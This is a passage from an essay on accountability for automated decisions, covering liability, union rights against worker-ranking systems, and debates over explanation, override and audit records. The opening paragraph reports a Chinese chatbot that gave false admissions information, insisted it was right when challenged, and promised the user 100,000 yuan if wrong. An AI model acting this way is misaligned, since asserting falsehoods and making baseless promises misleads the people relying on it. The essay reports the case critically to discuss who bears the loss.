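An earlier case shows how much loss a fault rule can leave with the user. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the campuses. A Zhejiang legal newspaper reports that when he objected, the chatbot repeated that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after he supplied information from the university's website, then suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan, but the court ruled that an AI system cannot make a legally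 binding promise and that the company had not made this one. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (宋 and 王, 2026) reports that the company was not liable, even though Liang had noticed, understood and proved the error. Another Chinese court held a provider responsible after its system invented criminal charges, so providers cannot count on always escaping liability.

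### Collective rights at work

An employee who suspects an error may not want to challenge her employer's software alone. A union or works council (an elected body that represents staff) can do it for her and compare her case with others. If staff representatives at the expense agent's company received a monthly list of refused claims, they might see that most of the disputed ones had European dates. No single employee has that list, and the manager has little reason to study it.

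Deliveroo ranked its Italian riders partly by whether they cancelled booked sessions too late, and gave higher-ranked riders first choice of future sessions. The ranking treated a rider who was ill or on strike the same as one who had simply not turned up. Three unions challenged the system in the Bologna Labour Court, which ruled in December 2020 that it was discriminatory. Deliveroo said it had already stopped using the system, so the ruling came too late to help many riders.

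An opinion article in IPS Journal argues that Europe should give all workers a common set of protections against such systems. Unions and works councils would help review the systems, and employers would record corrections so that repeated errors become visible. A named person would have the authority to change a result or pause the system, and workers would be protected from serious harm during a review. This last protection would keep a rider from losing weeks of work while waiting for an answer.

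Collective rights mainly make up for failures at the fourth step, where an affected person has no power and can't reach anyone who does. Employers have to hold meetings, do paperwork and accept slower changes to software, and representatives need training or paid experts. Not everyone has these rights. For example, rejected tenants and a babysitter dropped from a list by a parent's AI agent have no works council.

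### Are explanation and override necessary?

If safeguards that do not depend on someone noticing an error can prevent or correct errors by themselves, transparency, explanation and the right to override may not be necessary. The best-known argument against requiring explanations comes from the philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. They have also harmed patients with treatments based on convincing theories. London concludes that doctors should demand rigorous evidence that a system performs its particular task accurately, and should not accept a less accurate one because it is easier to explain.

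Suppose one system for reading scans misses 4 per cent of cancers and gives no explanations, while another misses 8 per cent but explains its findings. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, the first would miss 400 cases and the second 800. The explanations would make up for this difference only if they helped doctors find at least half of the cancers the second system missed, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to expect that.

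*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project in which a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The records showed this because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home might have sent away some of the patients in most danger. The researchers spotted the problem because the model consisted of rules they could read. They then rejected a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and they would have had no way to tell.

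London can answer that accuracy on old records does not prove a system is safe to act on, and that a proper trial would have exposed the flaw. That is right, but reading the rule exposed the flaw before any patient was at risk. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues audited had a different weakness, which was that it predicted costs well when it should have been predicting something else. Evidence of accuracy can replace an explanation only if somebody has chosen the right outcome and measured it.

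Many delegated decisions have no outcome that would show whether they were right. A landlord never finds out whether a rejected tenant would have paid the rent, and nobody can run a trial to test whether an expense policy is fair. A doctor and patient also normally want the same result, while a lender and applicant often don't. Rubel and colleagues would add that a person has reason to want an explanation of a decision about her own life even when it was correct. London's argument is therefore strong for reading scans but much weaker for tenancies and loans.

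The power to override individual decisions is not always necessary. Green warns that too much human involvement could make results worse when an algorithm has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. In such cases, an agency can do without a reviewer for each decision, but it still needs someone who can withdraw the system if its performance falls, since monitoring would otherwise serve no purpose.

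Transparency is the hardest of the three safeguards to do without, provided it gives records to someone who can act on them and not just a notice to the public. Green requires access to the source code, the training data and the development process before calling an algorithm trustworthy. An auditor without adequate records has little to compare. Pistillo and colleagues complain that the most extensive outside assessment so far of an AI company's research left most of the decisive evidence out of its published version. The assessors also had to drop a planned check on how much computing power went to safety.

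Liability also depends on records, and the defendant usually holds them. A *Beijing News* commentary on the Chinese opinion calls this imbalance the biggest difficulty in AI disputes. If a party refuses without good reason to hand over documents or data, the opinion lets judges accept the other side's claim that the material would have damaged the refusing party's case. Zhao adds that a developer sued for copyright infringement may have to produce its training records. These rules put more pressure on a company that hides its logs than on one that never kept any. If the expense agent does not record which exchange rate it used, the company has no record of the rate to withhold.

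Spending caps need the least disclosure, since the bank can enforce them without knowing why the agent wants to pay. But Bucci and Lu want a record of the authority behind each action, because without one a company can't tell afterwards whether the agent was authorized to make a payment.
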